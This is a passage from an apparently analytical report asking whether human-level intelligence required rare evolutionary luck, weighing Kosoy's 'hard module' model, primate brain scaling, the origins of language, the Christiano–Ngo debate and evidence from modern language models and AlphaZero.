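We would then see the rapid, ordinary improvement that followed the lucky discovery, but not the discovery itself. Engineers who could train something like the easy module might still never find the hard one. Kosoy concludes they would have to copy it from the human brain.

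The number of creatures that have lived limits how long a design evolution could have found by luck. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. If each were one random guess, they could have found a particular design of about 100 to 133 bits. Even with 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets like ours, random guessing could find a design of only about 3,450 bits, or less than half a kilobyte. A design that long is far too long for engineers to guess, but very short compared with a genome. Kosoy's model removes the limit by assuming an infinite universe, but it still depends on a crucial part of intelligence having no useful partial versions.

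The timing is also a problem for this model. If the hard module could have appeared at any time since our ancestors had everything else it needed, it should usually have taken much longer. Kosoy suggests that the relevant starting point was the evolution of hands, about 100 million years ago, and estimates that the Earth will have trees for another 600 million. On those figures, a very rare discovery would come within the first 100 million of the 700 million years about 14 per cent of the time. That is not low enough to rule out the model. But the evidence discussed earlier counts against the model much more strongly if the starting point was complex cognition.

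A commenter on the post objected that a problem can become exponentially harder as it grows and still be manageable at the size we care about. Kosoy agreed that human-level AI might be feasible even if the conjecture is true, and later called the post's treatment of observation selection effects "unforgivably oversimplified". The model is a useful warning that smooth recent progress can't rule out earlier luck, but there is little positive evidence for a hard module.

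### Did humans need a new kind of brain?

If enlarging an ape's brain was enough to produce human-level intelligence, engineers who had built something like an ape's mind might only need to scale it up. Scaling could fail if human intelligence required a new mechanism.

The anatomical evidence mostly favours the view that human intelligence came from scaling up a primate brain. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues found that the human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain of its size. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that our ancestors' abilities increased smoothly as their brains grew, and that the apparent jump came later, when culture began to accumulate. Fossils can't confirm that abilities rose smoothly, because they are much better evidence of a brain's size than of what it could do.

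Language is the best reason to suspect a new mechanism. The linguists Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky have argued that a small genetic change gave humans the ability to combine words into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases, without limit. Nobody has identified such a change. But in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo points out that no other animal seems to have even a simple version of language, not even parrots, which can form words. So even if most of the human brain is a scaled-up ape brain, language may have required something new.

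Ngo was responding to Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, who doubts that the jump from apes to humans predicts a similar jump in AI. Christiano argues that natural selection was not optimizing chimpanzees for technology, science or culture. Simple changes might have made them much better at all three, but those changes would have spread only if they helped individuals leave more offspring. Once culture became useful to our ancestors, selection for it could suddenly increase. AI developers, by contrast, keep trying to make their systems more useful, so he expects them to find such changes earlier and progress more steadily.

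If Christiano is right, human-level intelligence was rare because selection for it was weak, which wouldn't hinder engineers. Ngo gave rough probabilities for the main reason that other animals lack advanced cultural skills:

| Explanation | Ngo's probability |
|---|---|
| Evolution did not directly select for these skills | 45% |
| The skills are not very useful without better general and social abilities | 40% |
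| The skills are too complex for animals without those abilities to acquire | 15% |

Only the third explanation implies that the skills themselves are hard to acquire. The second could still matter to engineers, because a cultural skill might suddenly become useful once a system had the right supporting abilities. These explanations are guesses, but they show that someone can doubt Christiano's conclusion about steady progress without thinking intelligence is extremely hard to build.

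Ngo also thinks engineers will probably miss simple improvements, as evolution did. Many AI researchers neglected neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* emphasised their limits. Modern developers choose an objective and leave the details to training, so they may not notice which ability is missing, or may reward the wrong one. Ngo gave only a 30 per cent chance that people will continually pursue every simple change that would make AI much more powerful.

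He proposes a thought experiment to help settle the dispute. Suppose someone bred monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. On Christiano's view, the monkeys should improve much more steadily than our ancestors did. Ngo leans slightly towards thinking they would still make a sudden jump. The guppy experiment showed that selection can increase brain size quickly, but nobody has run a comparable experiment on culture.

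### What do current AI systems show?

In 1976 Moravec thought that computers were 100,000 to a million times too slow to match human abilities such as vision, and that engineers could close the gap in about ten years. According to the reply quoted above, the ideas of the time would probably not be enough even with a billion times more computing power. In 2010 Chalmers also thought that the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, and that no one had come close to finding them.

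Moravec's date was much too early, but his emphasis on computing power looks better now than it did then. Moravec (1998) argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI tends to improve as fast as researchers get better hardware. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that some of the scaling laws for language models held across more than seven powers of ten. By 2026 large neural networks could write long computer programs, solve difficult mathematical problems and answer questions on most academic subjects.

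Developers produced these abilities by training large networks to predict text and then training them further with feedback on their answers, without designing a separate module for each ability. This is the best evidence that general ability can come from scaling fairly simple methods. It counts against Kosoy's model in particular, because the networks became much more general without anyone copying a hard module from the brain. But developers also needed new ideas, including the transformer, the network design that most language models have used since 2017.

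Critics of this interpretation reply that the networks benefit from what evolution had already achieved. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. The models therefore learn from roughly 100,000 times as much language, all of it shaped by human intelligence. Imitating the results of human thought may be much easier than evolving the ability to produce them.

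But exposure to human culture is not enough. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home and tried to teach her to speak, but she learned only about four words. A chimpanzee's vocal tract makes speech difficult, but apes taught sign language haven't come close to a child's command of grammar. Language models did learn grammar, so engineers have found at least one kind of learner that can absorb far more of human culture than an ape.

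Some systems have also improved without copying human solutions. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a language model by rewarding correct answers to problems, without first showing it examples of how to reason through them. Its score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. However, the model had already learned from a huge amount of human text, and the result doesn't show that it could have improved this way without that text.

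Others deny that these systems are generally intelligent. Solé and Seoane wrote in 2022 that AI often failed even slightly outside familiar conditions, but that no longer describes the best systems well. Better reasons for doubt are that these systems need a lot of data and that most models don't keep adjusting their parameters from experience after training. Moravec noticed in 1976 that the hardest tasks to automate were those people do most naturally. Machines have since become good at recognising images and speech, but robots still can't handle unfamiliar objects as well as people can.

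This report counts intelligence as human-level only if it is sufficient for open-ended cumulative culture. AI systems already contribute to human knowledge, but nobody has shown that a group of them could keep improving a body of knowledge for generations without people. An AI could have enormous economic effects without passing this demanding test.

Whether AI inherits its abilities from humans matters more for biology than for engineering. Engineers can train AI on text humans have written, so they don't need to reproduce the history that made that text possible. But if they succeed this way, we can't infer that human-level intelligence evolves easily, because the training data would not exist unless such intelligence had already evolved at least once.

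Systems that learn without human examples would be a better test. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero was given only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. Within hours it was better than one of the strongest chess programs, but it didn't learn language or how to solve unrelated problems. If machines in a simulated world developed a language and a growing body of knowledge without learning from human data, we would have much better evidence that general intelligence doesn't require extraordinary luck.
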